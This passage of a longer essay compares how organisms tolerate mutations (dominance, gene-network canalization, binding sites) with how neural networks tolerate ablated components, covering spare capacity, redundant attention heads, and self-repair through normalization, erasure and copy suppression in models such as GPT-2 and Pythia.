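The chemical objection concerns how the enzymes share control of the flux. Let c be one enzyme's share of the sum 1/e₁ + … + 1/eₙ. Halving the amount of that enzyme leaves 1/(1 + c) of the flux, which is 91 per cent if c is 0.1 but only 53 per cent if c is 0.9. The shares must add up to 1, so in a long chain most must be small, but one can be large. *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients* (1996) identifies one way this can happen. The simple formula assumes that a reaction speeds up in proportion as its starting material accumulates. An enzyme already working at full capacity cannot speed up, so halving its amount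 may halve the flux. Kacser gave a 1987 paper the more cautious title *Dominance not inevitable but very likely*.

The other objection is that chemistry determines the shape of the curve but not an organism's position on it. Selection for higher flux alone would move the organism towards the flat part, and Hermisson and Wagner cite experiments in *E. coli* in which most variants of an enzyme had little effect for this reason. Haldane's safety margin would also put the organism there. De Visser and colleagues note that Wright, too, thought selection could modify dominance.

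In the ten-enzyme chain, more harmful mutations are more recessive. A mutation that destroys a gene copy lowers the flux by 9 per cent in a heterozygote and by 100 per cent in an organism with two mutant copies. A mutation that removes only a tenth of a copy's activity lowers the flux by 0.52 and 1.10 per cent, so a heterozygote suffers nearly half of the full effect. Real mutations follow the same pattern. This is some evidence against Fisher's theory, which does not predict the pattern because selection for a modifier depends on the mutation rate and not on how harmful the mutation is. But *Gene expression drives the evolution of dominance* points out that Haldane's theory predicts the pattern as well as Wright's does, so the pattern can't distinguish a congruent origin from an intrinsic one. Yeast genes that do not encode enzymes also follow the pattern, which a theory about enzyme chains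 does not explain.

Fisher's mechanism can work where heterozygotes are common. A modifier's advantage is roughly the frequency of heterozygotes multiplied by how much it improves their fitness. If half of the population is heterozygous and the modifier improves heterozygotes' fitness by 1 per cent, its advantage is 0.5 per cent, thousands of times larger than a typical mutation rate for one gene. Maize may be an example. In 1995, John Doebley and colleagues bred maize versions of two regions of the genome into teosinte, a wild relative. For every trait they affected, the maize versions were less dominant in teosinte than in maize, so dominance must depend partly on other genes. Doebley's team suggested that farmers had unintentionally selected modifiers while domesticating the plant.

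Hussain's *A dominance-assimilated liability model for complex fitness traits* describes Wright's theory and its extensions as the accepted paradigm. That seems right for rare harmful mutations, the kind that matter for genetic robustness. The maize result gives good reason to keep Fisher's mechanism for variants that stay common for a long time.

### Dominance in an alga with one copy of each gene

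If dominance evolved by selection on heterozygotes, it should be absent in a species that rarely has them. The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas* rarely does, because it normally grows with one copy of each gene. When it lacks nitrogen, its cells turn into gametes and fuse in pairs, and the fused cells soon divide into single-copy cells. *Chlamydomonas as a model system to study cilia and flagella* reports that some fused cells never divide in this way and keep two copies permanently. Researchers can therefore create heterozygotes that rarely occur in nature and test whether a mutation is recessive.

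In *A test of Fisher's theory of dominance*, Orr (1991) found that mutations in *Chlamydomonas* also tend to be recessive, and concluded that this "falsifies Fisher's theory of dominance".

The same reasoning applies to the hydra experiment on a model trained without dropout. In both cases, tolerance arose without the pressure proposed to explain it, so that pressure is not necessary. Selection on modifiers might still have strengthened dominance in flies, just as dropout might have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2.

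Both results leave other causes open. An alga might make surplus enzyme to cope with cold, as in Haldane's theory, and a network might learn to tolerate noise in its gradients. Orr's test also doesn't completely rule out selection for tolerance of mutation. Mutations that halve an enzyme's activity occur in single-copy cells too, and a surplus would protect against them. Dominance in artificial heterozygotes would then be a side effect. This explanation resembles the "natural dropout" conjecture, in which training accidentally breaks components, but it is less plausible for the alga than for the network, because the advantage of protecting one gene could not exceed that gene's mutation rate.

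The network experiment is the cleaner control, because there may have been some weak selection on heterozygotes in the alga. Fused algal cells briefly contain two copies of each gene, and an ancestor of the alga may have stayed in that state for longer.

Orr's result is easier to interpret, however, because Wright, and later Kacser and Burns, had already described a mechanism that predicts it. McGrath and colleagues had no comparable theory of why later layers respond to an ablation. The enzyme theory cannot directly explain that response, because it explains why organisms tolerate half the normal amount of an enzyme, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers.

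### Gene networks that settle down

Development depends on genes that switch one another on and off, and the way these networks work might itself make them robust. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, simulated populations of 500 organisms with ten regulatory genes each. A table of numbers specified how strongly each gene activated or repressed each of the others. The program started from a fixed pattern of gene activity and updated it repeatedly. If the pattern settled within 100 steps, it became the organism's trait. Otherwise, development had failed and the organism died.

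Siegal and Bergman found that such networks become robust even without selection for one best pattern, which biologists had usually assumed was the cause. They weakened that selection and then removed it, so that any stable pattern was as good as any other. Over 400 generations the patterns drifted away from the founder's, yet mutations still came to have less effect on them. Parents whose offspring often failed to develop were still at a disadvantage. To remove it, they let each pair in a further run keep producing offspring until one was stable, and robustness still evolved. They concluded that robustness is an emergent property of networks that develop stably, just as dominance is an emergent property of enzyme chains.

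The comparison with enzyme chains overstates how much of the networks' robustness is intrinsic. When three quarters of the possible connections existed, 73 per cent of mutations in the founding networks left development stable. That much is intrinsic, because the founders were random networks that happened to reach a stable state. The figure rose to 95 per cent after 400 generations, but only through repeated removal of unstable organisms, and the enzyme formula requires no such selection.

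That removal looks like selection for tolerance of mutation. About one offspring in ten carried a new mutation, so about 2.6 per cent of a founding network's offspring would be unstable mutants, compared with 0.5 per cent for an evolved network. Population size times mutation rate was 50, well within the range where Van Nimwegen and colleagues' theory predicts that populations will settle among robust genotypes. Letting each pair replace its failed offspring does not remove this pressure, because the replacements are more likely to carry whichever parental genes make development stable. If mutation and the mixing of parental genes both stopped, every stable network would do equally well and robustness would have no advantage. Tolerance was therefore selected for, in Sober's sense of the term.

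Part of the result looks like a by-product. Siegal and Bergman repeated the analysis without the unstable mutants and found that the remaining mutants had also come to resemble their parents more closely. Selection in the simulation favoured networks that still settled after a mutation, regardless of the pattern, but those networks also tended to settle into much the same pattern as before.

Hermisson and Wagner suggest that complex tasks may require densely connected networks, and that robustness may be a by-product of the dense connections. In the simulations, dense networks were not especially robust at the start, but selection increased their robustness the most.

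Siegal and Bergman apply their conclusion to yeast knockouts, arguing that biologists should not assume the buffering came from selection for an optimal trait. That caution is reasonable, but each of their mutations changed only one of about 75 connections, whereas deleting a gene would remove about 14. They did not test whether the evolved networks could survive such a deletion.

A model of a real gene network gives a clearer case of robustness without selection. Von Dassow and colleagues modelled the segment polarity genes, which help lay out each body segment of a fruit-fly embryo. Hermisson and Wagner report that the first version of the model to produce the correct pattern was also robust to changes in its parameters and starting conditions. No population evolved in the model, so selection for robustness could not have caused this. Hermisson and Wagner still hesitate to call it intrinsic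 robustness of a trait, because the model includes gene activity but not the body parts that the activity produces. Changing a parameter is also a milder test than deleting a gene.

### Traits that many genotypes produce

The first working network may have been robust because fragile solutions are harder to find. A trait that many genotypes produce is more likely to arise by chance than one that few produce, and it also tends to be more robust, because a mutation is more likely to lead to another genotype with the same trait.

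Binding sites provide a simple example. Suppose that a gene can be controlled by either of two regulatory proteins, and that a stretch of 12 DNA letters is available for the site. One protein needs 6 particular letters in fixed positions, and the other needs all 12. There are four possible letters at each position, so with k required letters

chance that a random stretch works = 1/4ᵏ  and  share of positions where a mutation is harmless = 1 − k/12

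The six-letter site turns up in one random stretch out of 4,096, and the twelve-letter site in one out of about 17 million. The six-letter site also tolerates mutations at half of the twelve positions, whereas the twelve-letter site tolerates none. Even if both proteins worked equally well, the more robust site would nearly always evolve first.

The six-letter site's robustness meets Hermisson and Wagner's criterion for being intrinsic, because every working site in the example tolerates mutation equally well. Selection therefore has no more robust version to favour. The random metabolic networks described earlier are a more realistic case and involve the loss of whole reactions. Nearly all of them were about equally robust.

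A common trait is not necessarily robust to mutation. Suppose a trait appears whenever a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Half of all strings have the trait, but changing any single digit removes it. The argument therefore requires genotypes with the same trait to be neighbours, which has to be tested empirically. Payne and Wagner report that they usually are in gene regulation. Most regulatory proteins bind dozens or hundreds of different sequences, and small mutations nearly always connect these sequences into large networks. In models of gene circuits, small mutations also usually connect the circuits that produce the same pattern of activity.

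The bias also has no effect if only one trait meets the organism's needs. An organism that needs the twelve-letter site must keep it, however fragile it is. In the binding-site example, the harmless mutations affect letters that the protein does not use, so this robustness comes from irrelevance, in the terms used earlier, rather than from redundancy or self-repair. The same counting argument applies to the parameters of a neural network, with the same limitation.

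Selection can add to the bias. In a large population that contained both binding sites, lineages with the six-letter site would slowly replace the others. A biologist who later found only the six-letter site could not tell whether that site had arisen first or had replaced the other.

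## Overparameterization: redundancy from spare capacity

Genomes acquire spare genes by accident, when a copying error duplicates a gene. Neural networks usually have spare capacity from the start, because engineers tend to build them with more parameters than they need to fit the training data.

Spare capacity makes redundancy possible but does not guarantee it. If a task needs ten units and the network has twenty, the extra ten might share the work or do nothing. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build wide networks that compute exactly the same function as narrower ones while using their extra units in different ways. Suppose that two units both output 1 when some feature is present, and that a later unit takes a weighted sum of their outputs, which should equal 1.

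| Weights on the two copies | Intact output | After losing the first copy | After losing the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 and −4.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the second copy is idle. In the last row, both copies carry the same information, but losing either one does more harm than losing the only copy would. Repeated information is therefore redundancy only if the remaining copy still does part of the job, as in the middle row.

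### How gradient descent divides the work

All three rows have zero loss under ordinary training, so the loss alone cannot determine which one the network reaches. The starting weights do. As in the two-component network described earlier, the gradient changes both weights by the same amount, so each ends at its starting value plus half of the shortfall:

final w₁ = starting w₁ + (1 − starting w₁ − starting w₂)/2

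If both weights start at 0, training ends with each at 0.5, whereas the earlier start of 0.8 and 0 led to 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from 5 and −5, it ends at 5.5 and −4.5. The first start produces an even split even though nothing in training rewards robustness. Once the loss is zero, the gradient is zero too, so the split persists. By contrast, mutation gradually destroys a spare copy of a gene that selection does not maintain.

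Dropout would pull all three starts towards equal weights, so researchers can distinguish the two causes by training a network from several starting points and checking whether the final division of work depends on the start. If it does not, something other than the ordinary gradient is evening out the weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, also evens them out in this example, so researchers should run the comparison without it.

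Many units share the output evenly only if their starting weights are small. If 100 identical units start near zero, each ends up contributing about 0.01 to the output. If their starting weights instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, that variation remains after training, and removing one unit typically changes the output by about 0.1.

The units in deeper networks contribute less evenly, because each contribution is a product of several weights and a unit that starts with a larger contribution also learns faster. Suppose two units start with contributions of 0.01 and 0.002, the weights within each unit start equal, and the training steps are very small.

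| Weights multiplied in each contribution | Final contributions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.99 and 0.01 |

An attention head multiplies several sets of weights together, which suggests that ordinary training will often produce one strong head and some weaker ones rather than several equally strong ones.

### Repeated neurons in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for redundancy in image classifiers that they trained without dropout. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a network with 512 such neurons, about 100 were enough to classify almost all of the training images correctly, so the layer contained roughly five groups that could each do this alone. The groups differed only by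 what looked like independent noise, and the full network did better on new images by averaging over them.

These copies appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on their training data. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, the network still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training examples, and no independent copies formed even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also links repetition to network size relative to the amount of data. It reports that many layers of very large networks have similar internal representations, and that the same pattern appears in smaller networks when researchers reduce the amount of training data.

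The need for weight decay fits the two-unit example, where it evens out the weights. This explanation is incomplete for deeper networks, because if each unit's contribution is a product of two weights, the minimum weight-decay penalty is the same whether the units contribute equally or one unit contributes everything.

Casper and colleagues found that explicit pressure of this kind mattered less. They varied the width of several image networks from a quarter to four times the standard size. In each network they counted two kinds of unit: those they could remove at random, and those whose activity they could calculate from other units in the same layer. In nearly all of their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of at least one kind. This happened in networks trained without weight decay or dropout, and adding either had only a modest effect. Changing the variance of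 the starting weights shifted the balance between the two kinds, which is consistent with the idea that starting weights help determine how a network uses its spare units.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict about weight decay, because Doimo and colleagues set a higher standard for redundancy. A unit can be predictable from its neighbours without belonging to a group that can do the whole task.

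### Removing attention heads

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) provides the best-known early evidence of spare capacity in transformers. They removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model with a BLEU score of 36.05. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and removing 4 of those improved it. In most layers, one of the 16 heads was enough. Other layers needed more. The largest drop, 13.56 points, came from keeping only the best head in the last layer linking the translation to the source sentence.

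Removing heads together did more harm than removing them one at a time. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads, and 40 per cent of BERT's, before performance fell noticeably. Since most heads were dispensable individually, this suggests that many had overlapping functions rather than no function, although the drop could also be the sum of many small losses.

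They also followed a smaller translation model through training. After the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the original score. The heads were therefore about equally important at first, and the model later came to depend more on some of them than others. This resembles the deeper version of the two-unit example, but dropout was routine when these models were trained, so they cannot separate the effect of spare capacity from that of dropout.

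Some removable heads are probably idle. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that direct surplus attention to a marker at the start of the text, and argues that researchers can remove so much from the higher layers because these heads are concentrated there.

Other heads overlap in where they attend. In *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) scored the similarity of attention patterns in neighbouring layers from 0 to 1. In a 24-layer BERT model, the most similar pairs of heads scored about 0.8, and most heads had a counterpart in the previous layer with a score of at least about 0.6. A model trained on random data showed less similarity than one trained on Wikipedia, so the repetition depends on what the model learns, not just on its size. They then built models that reused attention patterns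 from earlier layers, and these performed as well as standard models or better.

Newer models also contain heads that resemble one another. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the vectors that determine where each head attends and what it copies. In models including Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, a weighted combination of two to five other heads, usually in the same layer, could often approximate a head's vectors. On web text, five heads accounted for about 76 per cent of the variance in the vectors called keys. But replacing the original vectors with these approximations lowered average benchmark scores by 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points in two models, and by more in Llama. The approximation also depends on a calculation that the researchers added, so a model that lost a head would not automatically recover what that head did.

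Larger models also seem to tolerate losing a head better, though the comparison is difficult. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that ablating heads involved in interpreting ambiguous words did about 30 times more damage in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The paper suggests that heads in the larger model may overlap in function, since it has 16 times as many. But dividing the same work among 16 times as many heads would by itself reduce the damage from losing one by a factor of 16, which leaves only about a factor of two for extra robustness to explain.

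### Heads that learn the same job in parallel

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of redundant heads forming without dropout. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to find the matching image and copy its label, which is what an induction head does.

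All eight heads in the second layer developed some of this behaviour. Ablating any one of them except the strongest had almost no effect. The intact model's accuracy was 99.99 per cent, and it fell to about 98 per cent either when the strongest head was removed or when it was the only head left in the layer. The seven weaker heads together therefore performed about as well as the strongest alone. Singh and colleagues describe the heads' contributions as additive.

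Such copies do not always form. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who found that two-layer transformers often had just one induction head.

The extra heads may have helped the model learn. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, the model took longer to learn but eventually performed just as well, whichever head they chose. The two-unit example shows one possible reason. At a step size of 0.05, one unit closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap at each step, while two units close 20 per cent. Reducing the gap to 1 per cent of its original size takes 44 steps with one unit and 21 with two. Doubling the step size would speed up the single unit equally, so this advantage does not require redundancy.

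Having more heads also improves the chance that one starts with favourable weights. The strongest head in the full model was also the fastest to learn on its own, which supports this explanation.

If spare heads speed up learning, engineers who choose designs that train quickly will tend to choose models with redundant heads. In Sober's terms, this would be selection for fast learning and only selection of robustness. Gradient descent involves no comparison between the model and a slower one, so the benefit to learning could better explain why engineers provide spare heads than why a particular model divides the work among them.

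Redundancy could also improve the finished model's ordinary performance. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) suggests that repeating important relations across heads reduces noise. But in the simplified one-layer model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), redundant heads add persistent variance to the output unless the attention mechanism suppresses them. The paper notes that redundant components become harmless in a different task.

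### Similar layers in language models

Averaging may explain why whole layers overlap in function. If each of n layers makes an estimate with an independent error, averaging the estimates reduces the error variance to 1/n of a single layer's. Losing one of 32 such layers would raise the variance by only about 3 per cent, provided the remaining outputs were still properly averaged. Every extra layer would improve the intact model, so this redundancy could arise without selection for robustness.

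In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue that language models use most of their depth in this way. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small amounts for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Successive changes were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the alternative that the layers take small steps along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to about 200 results from Chinchilla models, the same family as McGrath and colleagues' model. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, as averaging predicts.

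To test this interpretation, the researchers trained small networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network's layers were independent of one another, the small networks' loss showed the same inverse relationship with depth. When its layers were identical, and so produced a smooth path, the loss eventually fell in inverse proportion to the cube of depth. These results make averaging a plausible explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. Their measurements also do not show what individual layers do. The first and last layers behave differently from the middle ones, and the middle layers may form groups that do separate jobs, with averaging only inside each group.

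It is less certain that larger models have more layers to spare. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the point where layers switch, on average, from opposing what is already in the residual stream to reinforcing it. On one set of questions, 11 of the smallest model's 28 layers came after that point, compared with 20 of the largest model's 64. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more layers that only refine earlier work.

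Another measure from Hu and colleagues, the first layer at which the model's top five candidates for the next token begin to resemble its final five, suggests the opposite. On the same questions, only 4 layers came after that point in the smallest model and 2 in the largest. However, they describe their measures as somewhat unstable, and a layer that refines a prediction may still be necessary.

### Are redundant solutions easier to find?

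The binding-site argument, that robust genotypes may arise first because they are more common, has a counterpart in neural networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) defines the parameter–function map as the relation between a network's parameter settings and the functions they produce. Many settings can produce the same function, and the paper argues that simple functions have far more settings than complex ones.

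As with the binding sites, a function that needs fewer particular settings is more likely to arise by chance and leaves more parameters free to change. It is robust to changes in those parameters because they don't affect it. Chance can also favour spreading a function across several components, because there can be more ways to share it than to concentrate it in one. If ten identical inputs have weights that are multiples of 0.1, cannot be negative and must add up to 1, there are 92,378 possible solutions. Only 10 of them rely on a single input, and in 92 per cent no input supplies more than half of the total.

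The main weakness of this argument is that gradient descent does not choose solutions at random. In the two-unit example, the starting weights determine which solution it reaches, no matter how much even solutions outnumber uneven ones. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses research by Mingard that treats training as approximately random sampling from the weight settings that fit the data. On that view, the preference for simple functions is present before training begins. But Doimo and colleagues note that gradient descent can also reach solutions that fit the training data and generalize badly. The number of solutions of each kind also depends on which weights are allowed, since large positive and negative weights can cancel in the intact network and make it fragile.

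Researchers also disagree about what the number of settings explains. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that some functions are orders of magnitude more likely than others to be found at random. It attributes the large number of settings that produce solutions that generalize well to the bias towards simplicity, and does not treat that number as a separate explanation.

### What sharing does not explain

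Sharing explains why losing a component does only partial damage. But the surviving component contributes no more than before, so self-repair is zero.

Singh and colleagues' eight parallel induction heads were all in the second layer, and each took its input from the residual stream before that layer. Removing one could not change the others' input, so it could not change their output either.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the backup heads are in later layers and contribute more when the name movers are removed. Spare capacity may explain why the model has these backup heads, but not why their contribution rises. For it to rise, the name movers must have been changing the backup heads' input.

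## Self-repair as a side effect of ordinary computation

To explain self-repair in a model that never lost a component in training, we need to know what the connections between earlier and later components do in the intact model. If they improve its predictions or come with its design, ordinary training is enough to explain them, and the self-repair is intrinsic.

### Normalization

The simplest self-repair mechanism is the final normalization step, which works even if no other head or MLP layer changes its output. Engineers include it to make deep networks easier to train, not to protect against ablation.

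Rushing and Nanda derive its effect for a head in the last layer, where no later component can react. Let L be the direction from which the model reads the correct token's logit, and S the number by which normalization divides the residual stream. In the intact model

logit = (stream · L) / S

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor to S′, so

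new logit = (stream · L + ΔH · L) / S′

The first term is the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale, multiplied by the same ratio. Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, ablating a head changes the direct effect by −0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The ablation removed 0.5, but normalization restored 0.19 by enlarging everything that remained. Normalization cannot replace a missing signal, so if the head had supplied the token's entire logit of 0.5, the logit would fall by the full 0.5.

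The ratio exceeds 1 only if the ablation shrinks the stream. If the stream has length 100 and the head supplies 2 units in the same direction, removing the head leaves 98 and the ratio is 1.02. If those 2 units are at right angles to the rest, the ratio is 1.0002. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the output of a head with a large direct effect often points the same way as the rest of the stream, because other components are promoting the same token.

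One test used a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor shrank for 91 per cent of these tokens after resample ablation, 99 per cent after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. With another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

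Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers and models. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The estimate covers only the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, and they capped each token's value between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw ratios were often extreme. The average could therefore mean that normalization restored everything on 30 per cent of tokens and nothing on the others. It is also a share of the direct effect, not of the repair. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model restores 0.6 in total, with 0.3 of that coming from normalization, then normalization accounts for half of the repair.

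Normalization also enlarges the logits of competing tokens. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the next-highest token has 8, scaling both by a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by only 0.04. Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between two names' logits, which may be one reason they attributed only about 14 per cent of the repair in GPT-2 XL to normalization. It never contributed more than 0.21 logits in that model, and it became slightly harmful once they had ablated more than about 140 heads.

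### Erasure

In the Chinchilla-type model, late MLP layers lowered the predicted token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call "erasure". Part of the compensation came from these layers lowering it less after an attention layer was removed. If an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the attention layer lowers the logit by only 0.3, which counts as 0.7 of self-repair.

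This happens only if the MLP layer is responding to the attention layer. If an earlier component had caused both contributions independently, removing the attention layer would leave the −0.7 in place and the logit would fall by the full 1.

Whether anything has been repaired is debatable. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy circuits whose output stays the same when a component is removed. In one, a later component always cancels the first, so the output is zero whether or not the first is present. In the other, the later component does nothing until the first is removed, then supplies the same value. Only the second circuit preserves a useful output. With partial erasure, the attention layer's net contribution was already 0.3 before removal, so its direct effect of 1 overstated how much removing the layer would reduce the output.

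After ablations early in the Chinchilla-type model, changes in attention layers contributed more to compensation than changes in MLP layers. The MLP contribution grew as the ablated layer got deeper, and by layer 22 the MLP response predicted compensation considerably better than the attention response did. Much of the compensation for losing a late attention layer therefore comes from reduced opposition from MLP layers.

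Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that layer repaired the most. The neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of a head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined.

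These neurons do not seem to be dedicated spares. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Besides the few neurons with large responses, many others changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled.

Erasure is less clearly useful to the intact model than normalization is. McGrath and colleagues suggest that late MLP layers may remove information the model no longer needs. Rushing and Nanda mention neurons that lower the probability of groups of related tokens, which would explain why different neurons respond on different text. In their Pythia-160M examples, the MLP layer as a whole nearly always pushed toward the correct token, even when its main repairing neuron pushed against it. Erasure could therefore be part of a useful calculation, but these experiments did not test whether the model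 predicts worse without it.

### Copy suppression

The best evidence that opposition is useful comes from L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that this head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers are about to copy from the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

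McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation on ordinary web text. They sampled cases from the 5 per cent where the head improved predictions most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted the pattern. When they removed everything the head did except copy suppression, it kept 77 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about what a single head does.

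Ordinary training penalises overconfidence. If one of two possible tokens is correct 95 per cent of the time, the average loss is lowest, at 0.20, when the model gives that token a probability of 95 per cent. The loss rises to 0.24 at 99 per cent and 0.35 at 99.9 per cent. Most heads made GPT-2 small more overconfident, but L10H7 made it less so, which is useful even when no other component is missing.

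McDougall and colleagues do not know whether the head formed for this reason. Early layers may learn to copy words too readily, and the head may correct for this. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to represent tokens and to score them, which could make it tend to repeat the current token. Pythia models use separate matrices but still have weaker forms of copy suppression, so the shared matrix cannot be the whole explanation. Under all of these theories, the head is useful in the intact model.

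Pythia was also trained without dropout, according to McDougall and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, as did Gupta and colleagues, which is further evidence that self-repair does not require dropout.

Copy suppression produces self-repair because the suppressing heads have less to suppress once a copying head is gone. McDougall and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. Most of the rest came from heads that respond in the opposite way.

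| Later head | While the name movers copy a name | After the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Attends more to the name and lowers its logit | Attends less and lowers the logit less |
| Backup head | Attends less to the name, whose logit it can raise | Attends more and raises the logit more |

The suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the unwanted copy remains in the residual stream and L11H10 suppresses it more. L11H10 performs its usual computation on a stronger signal, so no separate backup mechanism is needed.

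### Why larger models repaired less

A model can release only as much suppression as it already applies. Gupta and colleagues tested the consequences of this limit in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing them after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | About 1.1 logits | About 0.2 logits |
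| Share of the loss remaining after suppression falls | About 27 per cent | Nearly 90 per cent |
| Total repair from all sources | About 0.55 logits | About 0.12 logits |

The smallest model slightly overcorrected, while the largest lost most of what the heads had contributed. This decline in repair makes better sense if much of the repair comes from suppression that larger models need less. If self-repair were mainly a protection built from spare capacity, we might expect larger models to have more of it. However, this comparison covers one narrow task, so it does not show that larger models generally repair less.

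Gupta and colleagues converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the end. They propose that later suppression corrects the smaller models' overshoot, which suggests why larger models might need less of it.

They also followed four of the models through training. Suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, and in some cases both stayed weak. This is some evidence that the capacity for repair develops alongside an ordinary function. It does not show that the overshoot caused the suppression, because the researchers did not manipulate either one.

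### Correcting an unfinished prediction

Backup heads contribute more support after an ablation, and reduced opposition does not explain this increase. Rushing and Nanda's idea of iterative inference, in which each layer improves on the current prediction, can explain it if a head's output also causes later heads to do less of the same task.

In a simple version, the correct total is 1, the running total starts at 0, and each of four layers adds half of what is still missing. The layers contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, for a total of 0.9375. If the first layer is removed, the other three contribute 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the total falls only to 0.875.

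| Layer removed | Its contribution in the intact network | Fall in the final total | Share of the loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 87.5 per cent |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 75 per cent |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 50 per cent |
| Fourth | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 per cent |

After a layer is removed, each remaining layer follows the same rule as before, so no layer detects damage or serves only as a backup. The rule is also useful in the intact network, where every layer reduces the error. In the averaging described earlier, by contrast, layers make separate estimates, and removing one does not change the others. The toy network also shows why repair should be weaker near the end of a model, where fewer layers remain to correct an error. It does not capture the damage from removing an early layer whose output later layers need for other calculations.

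Rushing and Nanda found direct support for part of this account in heads that respond to their own output. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to the stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output, as we would expect if the output signals that a task is complete. But other heads increased their contribution when given their own output.

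The GPT-2 backup heads also fit the account, since they sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated. They may do this less on the name task because earlier heads have already moved the name.

A follow-up on fine-tuning gives preliminary evidence consistent with this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover grew steadily during further training on the name task, until its behaviour changed abruptly. Self-repair would grow like this if it came with the ability to do the task. But the paper measured self-repair in logits, so the growth could also reflect the head contributing more, which would leave more to repair.

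Rushing and Nanda report that heads that attend to the previous token, like the induction heads mentioned earlier, do not seem to undergo self-repair. They suggest that the tasks these heads perform may be so basic that the model assigns them to particular heads. Other tasks may require a sequence of specialized components that later layers cannot easily repeat. Iterative inference is therefore a plausible explanation of self-repair for some heads, but not a general law of transformers.

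McDougall and colleagues tested the proposal that backup heads respond to the predicted name itself. They removed that name's direction from the name movers' output and found little effect on most backup heads. These heads must depend on some other part of the signal, which the researchers did not identify.

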